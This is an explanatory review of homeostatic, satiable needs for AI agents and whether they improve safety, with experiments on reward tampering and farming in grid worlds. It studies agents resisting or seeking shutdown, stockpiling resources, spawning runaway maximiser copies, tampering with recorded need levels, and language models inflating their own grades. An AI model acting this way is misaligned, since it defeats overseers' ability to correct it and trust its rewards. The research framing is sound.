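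This solves the problem of running out unexpectedly but makes planning much harder. Coddington tried three planners on the rover problem with limits on charge, pictures, storage and position. One reported that no plan existed, and another ran out of time after 30 minutes. The third found a plan within the limits, but with unnecessary actions. The two planners that had failed found plans quickly when only one or two of these quantities were limited. When Coddington removed the charger at waypoint 5, the third planner also failed.

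The second version also does nothing without goals from the science team, because a limit on charge rules out some plans but does not prompt the rover to make one. Coddington therefore suggests combining the two versions. The planner would enforce limits on charge and position, because breaking either limit could strand the rover, and motivations would create goals to take pictures and send data.

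Maintenance goals are better than needs when a designer wants to check in advance that a plan never crosses a limit. They are worse when no plan can keep every condition, because a planner with strict limits then rejects every plan, while an agent that compares deficits can still choose the least bad one. A designer could give maintenance goals degrees and priorities, but that would effectively make them needs. Some recent work in reinforcement learning is close to this. Abel and Ho mention agents that track a running total so they can pursue goals such as keeping it within a given range.

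### When the plan and the need come apart

Suppose the household robot is on its way to the hall charger when its owner fits a fully charged battery. The robot no longer has a deficit, but it still hasn't reached its goal of being docked. If it checks only the goal, it will finish a pointless trip. The robot should therefore record which need each goal serves, and drop the goal if the need is satisfied in some other way.

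Dropping a goal is harder when the plan is half finished. Suppose the robot is building a toy shelf to help keep the room tidy, and the children put everything in the box before it finishes. The room is now tidy apart from the half-built shelf. If the robot needs five minutes to finish the shelf but ten to take it apart and put the pieces away, it should finish. The shelf will also be useful tomorrow, when the need for a tidy room returns. A robot that considers only its present deficits would miss this second reason. If its measure of tidiness also left out shelf parts, it would leave them on the floor.

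The robot also has to decide how often to reconsider its plan. Coddington warns that a system should not replan for every small change, but should still react to important ones in time. A selection threshold helps the robot choose between needs, but the robot can still waste effort by repeatedly changing its route to the same charger. A reasonable compromise is to check after each step whether the need remains and the next step is possible, and to replan only if either has changed.

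A need can also be satisfied when the robot starts a plan but become unmet before the plan is finished. Suppose the robot has a charge of 0.80 and must scan a cellar 15 minutes from its charger. The scan takes 60 minutes, so the whole trip takes 90 minutes, but the battery will last only 80. The robot's charge deficit is zero when it sets off, so a rule based on present deficits would not make it charge first.

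With a threshold of 0.40, the robot would turn back after 25 minutes of scanning, reach the charger with 0.25 left and charge for 11 minutes. The whole scan would take three trips and 172 minutes. If the robot planned ahead, it could first charge for four minutes to reach 1.00, then finish the scan in one trip and return with 0.10. This would take 94 minutes but leave less charge in reserve.

To do this, the robot has to charge beyond its set point. The extra charge doesn't reduce its present deficit, but it prevents a larger one later, so the robot has the same kind of reason to build up reserves as an agent has to save money.

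### Do all goals come from needs?

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman argued in a 2009 essay that an agent can acquire a motive without expecting any reward, which he called architecture-based motivation. In his account, internal reflexes can produce motives as ordinary reflexes produce movements. For example, a young animal might see something unfamiliar and immediately want to investigate it. Evolution may have favoured this reflex because animals that had it learned useful things, but the animal doesn't have to expect a benefit or even be able to represent one.

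If Sloman is right, motives can also arise without a need. A rule such as "if an unfamiliar object appears, adopt the goal of examining it" requires no level, set point or deficit. MADbot has a motivation of this kind, which Coddington calls safety. When the rover fails to carry out an action, the system creates a goal to reach a safe state, even though nothing has gradually run down beforehand. The goals the science team sends to the rover don't come from its needs either.

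Any trigger can be redescribed as a need. For example, one could say that the animal has a need to examine unfamiliar things, and that the deficit appears when it sees one. Redescribing triggers this way makes the claim that all motives come from needs true by definition. It is more useful to test whether a motive depends on how much the agent has recently acted on it. A robot has something like a satiable need for novelty if its interest declines as it examines more new objects and recovers over time. If it examines its twentieth new object of the day as eagerly as its first, and is no more eager after a week in an empty room, it has a reflex.

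Sloman's argument therefore limits what needs explain, but it is not a reason to avoid using them. A designer who wants to know everything an agent might try to do has to look at its reflexes and instructions as well as its needs.

### Planning over needs without a reward

Most of the systems discussed so far measure success by a reward, a drive or a utility. Ringstrom (2022), in *Reward is not Necessary*, proposed a "Self-Preserving Agent" that has internal states, such as hydration, but no reward signal. If the agent doesn't plan well enough, it can enter a death state that it cannot leave.

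Ringstrom and Schrater developed the method further. Their agent chooses actions by the probability of achieving a goal without breaking a constraint. From a state x, this probability, κ (kappa), is

κ(x) = the maximum over all actions of [gc + (1 − g)c × expected κ at the next state]

Here g is the probability that the action achieves the goal at this step, and c is the probability that it breaks no constraint. The first term covers success now, and the second covers surviving this step and succeeding later. Suppose the agent can reach a lake in two steps, each with a 20% risk of a fatal fall, or in four steps, each with a 5% risk. The short route succeeds with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and the long one with probability 0.95⁴ = 0.81, so the agent takes the long route. If two actions are equally likely to succeed, it chooses the one that is faster on average.

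The method also records when and where each route is likely to succeed or fail, which lets the agent plan for needs that will reopen. Its hydration falls at a known rate away from water, so it can predict its hydration on arrival from the length of the trip. If it has enough water for eight steps and the trip takes ten, it looks instead for a sequence that includes the lake. It does not have to calculate a separate plan for every combination of place and hydration level, which would quickly become impractical as the number of needs grew.

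In Ringstrom and Schrater's main example, a honey badger has to take honey and flowers to a friend across the mountains. It needs a key to open a door in the mountain pass, and it has to fetch this first because the smell of the other items would wake the bear guarding the key. It also has to drink from the lake on the way and avoid fire. Its movements sometimes go wrong, and the best plan succeeds with probability 0.3. The search can still grow exponentially as the agent considers longer plans, and Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that the method tends to make the agent too cautious.

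Although the designer doesn't specify a reward, the agent is still maximising a number. The formula for κ is the same as for expected undiscounted reward when the agent receives 1 for achieving the goal and 0 otherwise, and breaking a constraint ends the attempt. Ringstrom and Schrater's stronger claim is that their method keeps information about different events separate. An ordinary value function adds everything together, so nobody can tell from a value of 0.81 whether the agent is likely to die of thirst or fall into a fire, or when.

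A second number appears when the agent has to decide which goals are worth pursuing. Ringstrom and Schrater use empowerment, which measures how many different outcomes the agent can reliably bring about. If the agent's actions always have the intended effect, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes it can reach. An agent that can reach eight has an empowerment of 3 bits, one that can reach 16 has 4 bits, and a dead agent has 0. The agent chooses the plan with the largest expected value of

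empowerment after the plan − empowerment before it

So a scalar does return, as a difference between before and after, much as in homeostatic reward. Ringstrom and Schrater reply that the agent calculates this number from its own model of the world rather than receiving it from outside. A key is valuable to the agent because of the doors it opens, and the agent can work this out without anyone assigning a reward to keys. This explains where value comes from better than a reward function does, but it doesn't show that an agent can choose among its needs without reducing them to one number.

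Empowerment also differs from a drive in that the agent's hydration has no set point, only a level at which the agent dies. A half-hydrated agent has a reason to drink only if the water would help it complete a plan or give it more options. Ringstrom's *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization* proposes empowerment as a way for agents to generate goals throughout their lives. But no amount of empowerment is enough for the agent. Going from 8 outcomes to 16 adds one bit, and going from 16 to 32 adds another, so the agent always has a reason to gain more control if it can.

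## Whether satiable needs make an agent safer

A need that an agent can satisfy completely removes one reason for it to keep acting. Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argue that this makes agents safer. (Roland Pihlakas also worked on soft maximin, and Three Laws is his co-author's forum name.) Their concern is the agent that maximises one quantity forever, such as an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. They would instead give an agent several needs, each with a set point, and reward it at every step with

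R = −[w₁(target₁ − actual₁)² + w₂(target₂ − actual₂)² + …]

where the w's are weights. This is minus a drive with squared, two-sided deficits.

Proponents of satiable needs argue that an agent with such needs has no reason to pursue more of what it already has enough of, and that it treats an excess as harmful. Because it has to meet all its needs, each one limits how far it pursues the others. They also argue that the agent comes to rest when it lacks nothing, and that people can then interrupt or correct it more easily. Pihlakas presents all this as necessary for safety but not sufficient.

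### One insatiable preference is enough

An agent that needs 100 paperclips and has them gains nothing from a 101st, so it has no reason to take over a steel mill. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that satiability limits an agent in this way only if all of its preferences are satiable. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't hoard oxygen canisters. The same people may also want to improve the world and never run out of ways to do it, so their preferences as a whole are insatiable.

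Even a very weak insatiable preference can lead an agent to hoard once its other needs are met. Suppose the household robot has its three needs and also values each photograph it files at 0.001, without limit. While its battery is low, it ignores the photographs. Once all three needs are at their set points, it can gain only by filing more photographs, and a disk with room for 10,000 more is worth 10.

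Pihlakas and Three Laws accept that some objectives, such as money or protection against future risks, have no upper limit, but say that these should have diminishing returns. If an amount of money x is worth ln(1+x), going from one million to two million adds only 0.69, so the agent would not let a need run far down to get it. But it would still take the second million if its needs were satisfied and the effort was small, so diminishing returns do less to protect other people's money than to protect the agent's own needs.

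Yudkowsky and Soares add that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one will be hard or impossible to satisfy. If each preference had an independent 5% chance of being insatiable, an agent with ten preferences would have a 40% chance of having at least one insatiable preference, and an agent with 50 would have a 92% chance. A designer who writes the needs by hand can check each formula, but preferences that emerge from training have no written formula to check.

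### A need that is 99% satisfied

An agent with even a single modest goal may never be certain that it has achieved it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a superintelligence that cares only about painting a particular car red. It could use any amount of energy to make extra sure that the car was red.

Suppose the deficit is 0 if the car is red and 1 if it isn't, and the agent is 99% sure the car is red, so the expected deficit is 0.01. Suppose also that each inspection, with a repaint if needed, removes 90% of the remaining risk. The first inspection then lowers the expected deficit by 0.009, the second by 0.0009, and so on. If each inspection carries an effort penalty of 0.001, the agent makes one and stops. With a penalty of 0.000001 it makes four, and with no penalty it never stops.

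Suppose the household robot has this need and the room has a deficit of 0.20. Tidying lowers that deficit by 0.02 a minute, and an inspection also takes a minute. With a linear drive and equal weights, a minute of tidying is worth more than twice as much as the first inspection, so the robot tidies for ten minutes before it inspects the car. When the children scatter the toys again, it goes back to tidying. Its other needs therefore limit inspections to its spare time, which may still be several hours a day.

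Whether squaring the deficits helps depends on when the robot squares them. If it squares its expected deficit, 0.01 becomes 0.0001 and the doubt hardly matters. If it squares the deficit in each possible outcome and then averages, the result is still 0.01, because 1² is 1.

Other needs also stop competing if the agent can do several things at once. A commenter on Pihlakas and Three Laws's post gives the example of an AI that could build a fortress around its paperclips while attending to everything else. Similarly, a robot that can hire people or run copies of itself doesn't have to choose between the toys and the car.

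A more direct solution is to make confidence satiable as well, for example by treating the need as satisfied once the agent is at least 95% sure that it is. Pihlakas and Three Laws want a similar limit on safety checks, since an AI could otherwise use up the universe's resources verifying that it was safe. However, a commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) notes that an agent that must never fall below such a threshold could blind itself after reaching it, because bad news could then not lower its confidence.

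### Stockpiles and protected supplies

A penalty for excess doesn't remove an agent's reason to build up reserves, because the penalty applies only to the need level. The household robot would stop charging at 0.80 but could still stockpile spare batteries.

The agent also has a reason to protect its supply. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each day that somebody permanently removes the robot's charger. The chance of losing it is then 31% within a year and 97% within ten years. How much this matters to the robot depends on how much weight it gives the future. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the robot weighs this risk at about 0.9% of an immediate loss. With a discount factor of 0.999, it weighs the risk at about 50%, and so has a much stronger reason to bolt the charger to the wall or keep its owner away from the plug.

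A designer can weaken this motive by limiting how far ahead the robot plans. A robot that plans only a few days ahead can still charge before a long scan, but it will neglect slower problems, such as a battery that wears out over three years.

Making the supply more reliable can also give an agent less reason to stockpile. People on land expect to have air tomorrow, so they don't store oxygen the way a diver does. A later section covers *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, which applies a similar idea to unintended preferences in AI models.

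### Penalising excess may require more control

The penalty for excess is useful when something the agent started doesn't stop once the need is met. If a machine makes 100 paperclips and keeps going, a two-sided need gives the agent a reason to switch it off, which a one-sided need does not.

However, holding a quantity at a set point can require more control over the world than keeping it above a minimum. A robot that has to keep a greenhouse at 15°C or above only has to deal with the cold. If it has to maintain exactly 21°C, it also has to deal with sunshine, heat from nearby buildings and visitors who leave the door open. If people cause most of the variation, controlling their behaviour may be the easiest way to keep the temperature steady. In the example of the car, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

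A wide band reduces the problem. Pihlakas and Three Laws also suggest adding needs for low impact and human autonomy. If low impact is defined as keeping the surroundings as they are, the robot has a reason to stop other people from changing them. The designer therefore has to count only the changes that the robot itself causes, and the robot has to estimate what would have happened without it.

### How far needs restrain each other

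If the household robot guarded the car all day, its battery, room and map might each develop a deficit of 0.5. Together these would add 0.75 to its squared drive, far more than the 0.01 it could subtract by removing its doubt about the car. Pihlakas and Three Laws describe this kind of restraint.

Satiable needs only protect against damage that the needs measure. If a robot sold a neighbour's bicycle to pay for a guard, none of the deficits in its needs would increase.

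In the comments on Armstrong's post, he and a commenter disagree about whether having many targets helps. Suppose an agent wants a quantity U₁ to exceed N₁ and another quantity U₂ to exceed N₂. Armstrong points out that this can be written as a single target, that the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂ should exceed zero, so the number of targets makes no formal difference. The commenter replied that the number matters in practice because the more things an agent has to preserve, the more likely it is that anything the designer forgot depends on one of them, which makes a plan that ruins the forgotten thing harder to find.

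Giving an agent more needs plausibly makes it safer if those needs describe things that people care about. An agent that needs clean air, quiet streets and healthy residents will probably leave the local park alone, even though none of its needs is about parks. Needs for electricity, storage and processor time offer no such protection, and an agent satisfying them may compete with people for those resources. Each added need also raises the chance that at least one is insatiable, so adding needs helps most when the designer can choose and check them.

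### Coming to rest and being switched off

A maximiser has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't increase its total while it is off. Pihlakas and Three Laws argue that an agent with satiable needs has less to lose. If switching the agent off ends its rewards, an agent with a drive of 0.7 can gain at most 0.7 by staying on, because the return from homeostatic reward can't exceed the current drive. A fully satisfied agent can gain nothing. By comparison, a robot that receives +1 at every step with a discount factor of 0.99 loses a return of 100 when it is switched off.

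The satisfied agent may even prefer to be off. Suppose its drive alternates between 0 and 0.5 as a need arises and is met. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return from staying on is about −0.25, compared with 0 if it is off. Pihlakas and Three Laws's formula penalises the drive itself at every step, which lowers the return from staying on to about −25. An agent trained this way could have a strong incentive to get itself switched off, perhaps by misbehaving.

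The designer can remove this reason by continuing to count deficits while the agent is off, but then a robot whose room will get messy in its absence has a reason to stay on. Whether satiable needs make an agent easier to switch off therefore depends on how the designer treats its needs after shutdown. It also depends on when people interrupt the agent, which is most likely to be while it is working to reduce a deficit.

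An agent that will eventually rest can still do harm before then. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI might be satisfied with the resources of a single solar system, which could be ours. It might also treat people as a threat to its supply, or destroy their surroundings while reaching its set point because it had no reason not to. An agent can also come to rest by tampering with its recorded need levels, which the next section covers.

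### From satisficer to maximiser

Armstrong argues that an agent that accepts a good enough result may still turn itself into a maximiser. His satisficer accepts any outcome in which its expected utility reaches a certain level. If utility is the number of paperclips and the level is 9, a 90% chance of ten paperclips is enough. A maximiser would achieve at least as much expected utility, except where others penalise maximisers. So if the satisficer can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest way to reach its level.

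A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its level only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a level of nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she gets ten if she refuses them. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her level. A maximiser would refuse the nine and could expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

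This argument depends on whether the limit applies to the expected number of paperclips or to the number in each outcome. Armstrong applies it to the expected number, so his satisficer would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of ten billion paperclips, which has an expected value of 10. With a satiable need, the limit applies to each outcome. Any number above nine then counts as nine, so the gamble is almost worthless, and Sally expects 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself. Another commenter made much the same objection. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and both agreed that their remaining dispute was about words.

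An agent with satiable needs can still be unsafe, because it might build a maximiser to work for it. If it has a one-sided need, for at least nine paperclips, it would not object if its assistant made a billion. A two-sided need, for exactly nine, gives it a reason to choose an assistant that stops, but the agent can still keep working to become more certain that the need is met. One commenter on Pihlakas and Three Laws's post imagines an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and slightly dislikes all effort. It could rent a server and run a copy of itself without that dislike. The copy would then keep working to raise the probability that the bin holds 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%.

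Pihlakas replied that the original would be responsible for any damage such a copy did, and that it should have other needs which the copy could harm. He also said that the customer probably wants to take the paperclips away, so nobody needs to guard them forever. These are sensible instructions for a designer, but they work by giving the agent more needs or a goal that ends. The agent will avoid making a runaway assistant only if the assistant would interfere with one of those needs.

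### Aiming at a target instead of a maximum

An agent that minimises its drive still searches for the best available policy. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent that does not maximise. The user gives it an aspiration, which is a range of acceptable values for the expected total of one or more measured quantities, and the agent can use any policy that meets it.

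Suppose a robot has two watering rounds left in the greenhouse, can pour 0, 2 or 5 litres in each, and has an aspiration of 6 litres in total. A maximiser would pour 5 litres twice. The aspiration-based robot first works out what it can still achieve, and rules out pouring nothing now because it could then pour at most 5 litres in total. If it pours 5 now, it has 1 litre left to aim for, and can choose 0 or 2 with equal probability in the last round. If it pours 2 now, it has 4 left to aim for, and can choose 5 with a probability of two-thirds and 2 otherwise. Both plans average 6 litres in total.

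With several quantities, the aspiration is a region instead of a number. In one example from Dima and colleagues, the agent must buy ten oranges or apples, in any combination, for at most one euro per item. The set of achievable averages may have a complicated shape, so the algorithm uses a simpler shape inside it, such as a triangle for two quantities or a tetrahedron for three. Each corner is the average result of one fixed policy. At each step, the algorithm shifts and shrinks the aspiration to keep it achievable. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will meet any aspiration that overlaps the initial shape if its model of the world is correct.

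Besides making a goal satiable, an aspiration can limit how much certainty the agent seeks. If the aspiration is a probability of at least 95% that a car is red, the agent has no preference between 95% and 99.9%, and so no reason to keep inspecting the car once it reaches 95%. Many policies usually meet an aspiration, so the agent can also choose among them by separate safety criteria. Dima and colleagues discuss several that are meant to favour conservative behaviour.

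Much of the method's safety depends on those criteria, because the guarantee covers only the average. The greenhouse robot could also meet its aspiration by pouring 10 litres with a probability of 0.6 and none otherwise, which might drown the plants or leave them dry. The method also assumes a finite world in which no situation recurs, so a designer would have to divide recurring needs into separate episodes, such as days. The guarantee also does not prevent the agent from meeting its aspiration by delegating to a maximiser.

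### Trained agents in grid worlds

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tested whether standard learning agents can acquire satiable needs. The agents lived in a walled five-by-five grid. In the homeostasis test, an agent could sense its food level and lost points when the level was too low or too high. Further tests added water, then gold, which the agent could collect without limit, and then silver. Eating could not make up for thirst, and the agent did best by collecting both metals.

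In the sustainability test, food grew back more slowly as it became scarce and never returned once it was gone. In the sharing test, two agents had one square of food between them, and only one could eat at a time. An agent scored for cooperation whenever it let the other eat.

Pihlakas trained agents with three common reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), using three network designs for each. Training lasted about a million steps, and he repeated it 100 times. He compared the trained agents with one that acted at random and one that followed handwritten rules. The table gives average scores, using the best trained agent for each test. "New layouts" means the positions of objects changed between episodes. The scores for the random agent and the handwritten rules are from new layouts.

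| Test | Random | Best trained, new layouts | Best trained, fixed layout | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food without limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.75 | 19.90 |
| Food homeostasis | −90.75 | −90.68 | −72.91 | 8.20 |
| Food and water homeostasis | −181.76 | −182.10 | −169.57 | 16.12 |
| Food, water and gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −164.60 | 16.73 |
| Sustainability | 9.04 | 4.67 | 5.88 | 0.64 |
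| Food sharing | −87.45 | −81.79 | −3.64 | 41.50 |

When more food was always better, the best agents performed as well as the handwritten rules. When they had to keep their food level within a band (food homeostasis), they did no better than chance in new layouts, and only somewhat better when the layout stayed the same. The small language model GPT-4o-mini scored −92.75 on food homeostasis in a single trial (a later section covers Pihlakas's other tests of language models). In the sustainability test, the random agent came first because it was slow to find the food, which gave the food time to spread.

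A satiable reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to stop when it has enough. Failure to learn this may have more to do with the training than with homeostasis. Yoshida and colleagues' simulated animals learned to balance two nutrients, but they trained for up to 150 million steps. Averages can also hide rare failures. Pihlakas reports cases in which DQN performed notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%, which would be a serious problem in a deployed system.

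None of these tests measures whether satiable needs make an agent safer. Measuring this would require training otherwise identical agents with satiable and insatiable rewards, then comparing how much they hoard or how they respond to interruption. Pihlakas plans tests of interruptibility and of whether an agent accepts changes to its objectives. In another planned test, an agent could create assistants that are either aligned or runaway optimisers, and would have to learn to create only aligned ones.

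## What happens when an agent can reset its own needs

The agents in Pihlakas's tests could fill a need only by finding food or water. A robot that could write to the memory storing its need levels could record a full battery without recharging. Chase Metoyer's preprint *Satisfied, Not Solving* tests what learning agents do when they have a similar option. One might expect homeostatic reward to be safe from exploitation, because its return is bounded and an agent therefore has little to gain.

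### Tampering and farming

Tampering means changing the recorded need level directly, without doing what the need was meant to bring about. The household robot would be tampering if it recorded the room as tidy while the toys were still on the floor. If it tipped out the toy box and filled it again, its records would be accurate, but it would be tidying a mess it had made itself. Metoyer calls this second exploit farming.

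*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction. It defines reward tampering as improper influence on the process that produces the reward, and excludes cases where an agent exploits a badly chosen reward function. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself or with the information that goes into it. The paper's example of tampering with the information is a self-driving car that uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, then stops driving. Metoyer's agents can tamper only with the information, because they can change the need levels but not the formula.

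*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) includes examples of each exploit in small text-based worlds. In Boat Race, an agent is supposed to complete laps but can farm the reward by stepping back and forth over one tile. In Tomato Watering, it can tamper by using a bucket to make dry tomatoes look watered. Without training on the task, GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 for tomatoes that appeared watered and 3.4 for tomatoes that were actually watered.

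Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has less reason to falsify information it uses for its own decisions. A robot that always recorded its battery as full would soon run out of power. Metoyer's agents have no such reason to keep their records accurate, because an unmet need lowers their reward but does them no other harm.

### The two tasks

Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. It sees its own need levels and a seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it. If it finishes at step t and the time limit is T, its task reward is

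1 − 0.9 × t/T

Finishing DoorKey in 20 steps therefore earns about 0.97, and running out of time earns nothing.

The agent also receives homeostatic reward for the three needs described earlier: to explore, grasp and open. Every deficit starts at 0.5, so the starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. In DoorKey, the agent relieves these needs by seeing a new view, picking something up, and opening or closing the door. In KeyCorridor, only picking up the key and opening the locked door count. Deficits grow by 1/160 per step, so an unrelieved deficit goes from 0 to 1 in 160 steps.

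One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. In half of the comparison, Metoyer made this action set all three deficits to zero. An agent that uses it on the first step immediately receives a reward of 0.75.

The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, then changes the policy in small steps to make the better actions more likely. In some settings, the algorithm also rescaled these estimates within each batch of experience, a common practice called advantage normalisation. Each setting had 20 runs of two million steps. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training.

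### Why giving up the task never pays

An earlier section showed that the return from homeostatic reward equals the starting drive minus amounts that can't be negative. This still holds when a reset sets the next drive to zero. So however often the agent resets its needs, it can collect at most 0.75 from them. If it also fails the task, 0.75 is the most it can receive in total.

Suppose the agent resets its needs on the first step and then takes the shortest route to the DoorKey goal, which is 17 steps on a typical layout. With a growth rate of 1/160 and a discount factor of 0.99, it receives about 0.82 for the task and at least 0.72 from its needs, whose deficits have little time to grow back. The total of 1.54 is about twice what it could get by resetting its needs forever.

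If the needs grew fast enough, solving the task might not be worthwhile, because the rising drive would reduce the agent's reward on the way to the goal. Metoyer checked this by calculating the return from solving 200 layouts of each task. At the growth rates used with the reset, the best route tried on each layout returned at least 1.46. The most marginal case was DoorKey without the reset at a growth rate of 1/20, where the shortest route returned 0.75 or less on 35 layouts. Even there, the agent could solve every layout with a return of at least 0.97, usually by dropping the key and picking it up again once on the way.

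The best policy does tamper a little. In a simplified version of DoorKey, it resets its needs once at a growth rate of 1/160 and twice at 1/40, then reaches the goal. But these resets add only 0.012 and 0.048 to its return. An agent that maximised this reward would therefore tamper briefly and still do the task. (The calculations assume that the agent can see the whole grid, which the trained agents could not.)

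### What the agents did

The table gives the number of solved runs out of 20.

| Task | Growth rate | Advantage normalisation | Without the reset | With the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 20 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 20 | 0 |

In total, agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and 2 of 80 with it.

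The agents' behaviour was close to random, so it doesn't show that they became addicted to the reset. Entropy, which measures how random a policy is, can be at most 1.95 with seven actions, and the median was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four DoorKey settings with the reset. An agent that acted completely at random would use the reset on 14% of steps. These agents used it on 6% or 10% of steps at the slower growth rate, and on 27% or 19% at the faster one. They had learned something about how often to reset their needs, but not much about the task. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

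Few of the agents that failed had learned the task and then abandoned it. In all but one of the 80 runs, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. Of the 77 runs that reached it but ended in failure, only 7 had achieved a success rate of at least 10% and then lost at least half of it. In the other 70, the agent had mostly found the goal by chance.

When Metoyer tested the trained agents on the 200 DoorKey layouts, they collected 93–96% of the maximum return from their needs, but their total return was less than half of what they could have earned by solving the task.

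The failure of Metoyer's agents was therefore in the learning, since the reward already favoured solving the task. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) investigates a different problem. It sets out conditions under which an agent always does better by controlling its reward than by working on its task. In its experiments, language models whose own grades determined their reward gave themselves higher grades without becoming more accurate. A designer could address this problem by changing what the reward favours.

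### Why the agents may have failed to learn

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting almost at random resets its needs so often that it already collects most of the return available from them. It gets some relief at every reset but rarely reaches the goal. With advantage normalisation, these frequent rewards may set the scale for the whole batch, so the occasional success has less influence on what the agent learns.

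The reset also reduces the reward for useful actions. Picking up the key at the start of an episode lowers the drive by 0.5² = 0.25. Ten steps after a reset, the grasping deficit is only about 0.06 at the slower growth rate, so picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.004. The agent therefore loses nearly all of the reward that would have guided it to the key and the door.

This loss of guidance can't be the whole explanation, because it would only make resettable needs as unhelpful as having no needs, and they were worse. With advantage normalisation, agents that received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for agents with resettable needs. In KeyCorridor, the numbers were 20 and 0. The resets must also have interfered with learning from the task reward. Without normalisation, neither kind of agent solved DoorKey in any run, so that comparison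 doesn't help identify the cause.

Çağatan and Zhao found a similar failure when they trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on Boat Race. The models learned to step back and forth over a single tile, which earned about 22 points per episode, although completing laps would have earned roughly 50. A small bonus for more random behaviour made no difference, and a large one made training collapse. The causes may differ from those in Metoyer's case, because these models settled firmly on an exploit while Metoyer's agents stayed close to random.

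### Charging for the reset

Metoyer also tried subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward each time it reset its needs. The table gives the results for DoorKey at a growth rate of 1/160 with advantage normalisation.

| Cost per reset | Runs solved, out of 20 | Share of steps spent on resets | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
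| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

A penalty of 0.1 per reset was enough for the agents to solve the task in every run, even though the first reset of an episode can earn 0.75. Later resets earn much less. If 16 steps have passed since the last reset, each deficit is at most 0.1, so another reset earns at most 0.03, which is more than a penalty of 0.01 but less than one of 0.1. A random agent would also reset its needs about 91 times in a full-length episode, losing about 9 points with the 0.1 penalty. The whole task is worth at most 1 point, so the agent has a strong incentive to stop acting randomly.

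This result was better than Metoyer's prediction that agents would solve the task in only 3 of 20 runs at this cost. Agents with the reset still learned more slowly than those without it. Their average success rate over training was 0.60, compared with 0.90.

A designer can penalize only tampering that they know about and can detect, and blocking it would often be simpler. A penalty is more useful when the agent has a legitimate reason to change the record. For example, the household robot might have to recalibrate its battery reading after its owner replaces the battery.

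Everitt and colleagues discuss another approach, proposed by Bill Hibbard, in which the reward depends on what the agent believes about the world instead of on its latest reading. A robot that falsified its tidiness reading would still believe the toys were on the floor, so it would gain nothing. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and those beliefs include the facts that matter for the task.

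### Farming one need while the others grow

Some agents without the reset exploited the need to grasp by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. In DoorKey with advantage normalisation, this became more common as the needs grew faster. It happened in none of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/160, 4 at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. The 9 runs at 1/40 are all the failures without the reset in the first table.

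Farming also left the agents worse off. At a growth rate of 1/20, it kept the grasping deficit low, but the deficits for exploring and opening rose almost to their maximum of 1. The agents therefore received between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode from their needs, although solving the task would have given them a positive return.

Without normalisation, none of 100 DoorKey runs ended in farming. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for each event, the agents farmed the bonus in all 20 runs, picking up the key about 297 times per episode and earning 77 points from the bonuses. Here the bounded reward prevented an exploit that an unbounded one encouraged. Turning normalisation off isn't a general solution, though, because the agents with the reset still failed, as did those with only the task reward.

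In KeyCorridor, no run ended in farming, even at a growth rate of 1/20. The agents farmed for a while, typically peaking at 28 pick-ups per episode, but then stopped and solved the task. They may have stopped because KeyCorridor was easier to learn. Metoyer had suspected that DoorKey agents started farming because they discovered it before they found the goal. But when some agents began their early training episodes in the room with the goal, 10 of 20 runs still ended in farming, about the same as before.

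### Whether refilling needs helped

Without the reset, needs with a growth rate of 1/160 raised the number of solved DoorKey runs from 11 to 20 under advantage normalisation. However, picking up the key and opening the door are steps in the solution, so the designer had built hints into the needs.

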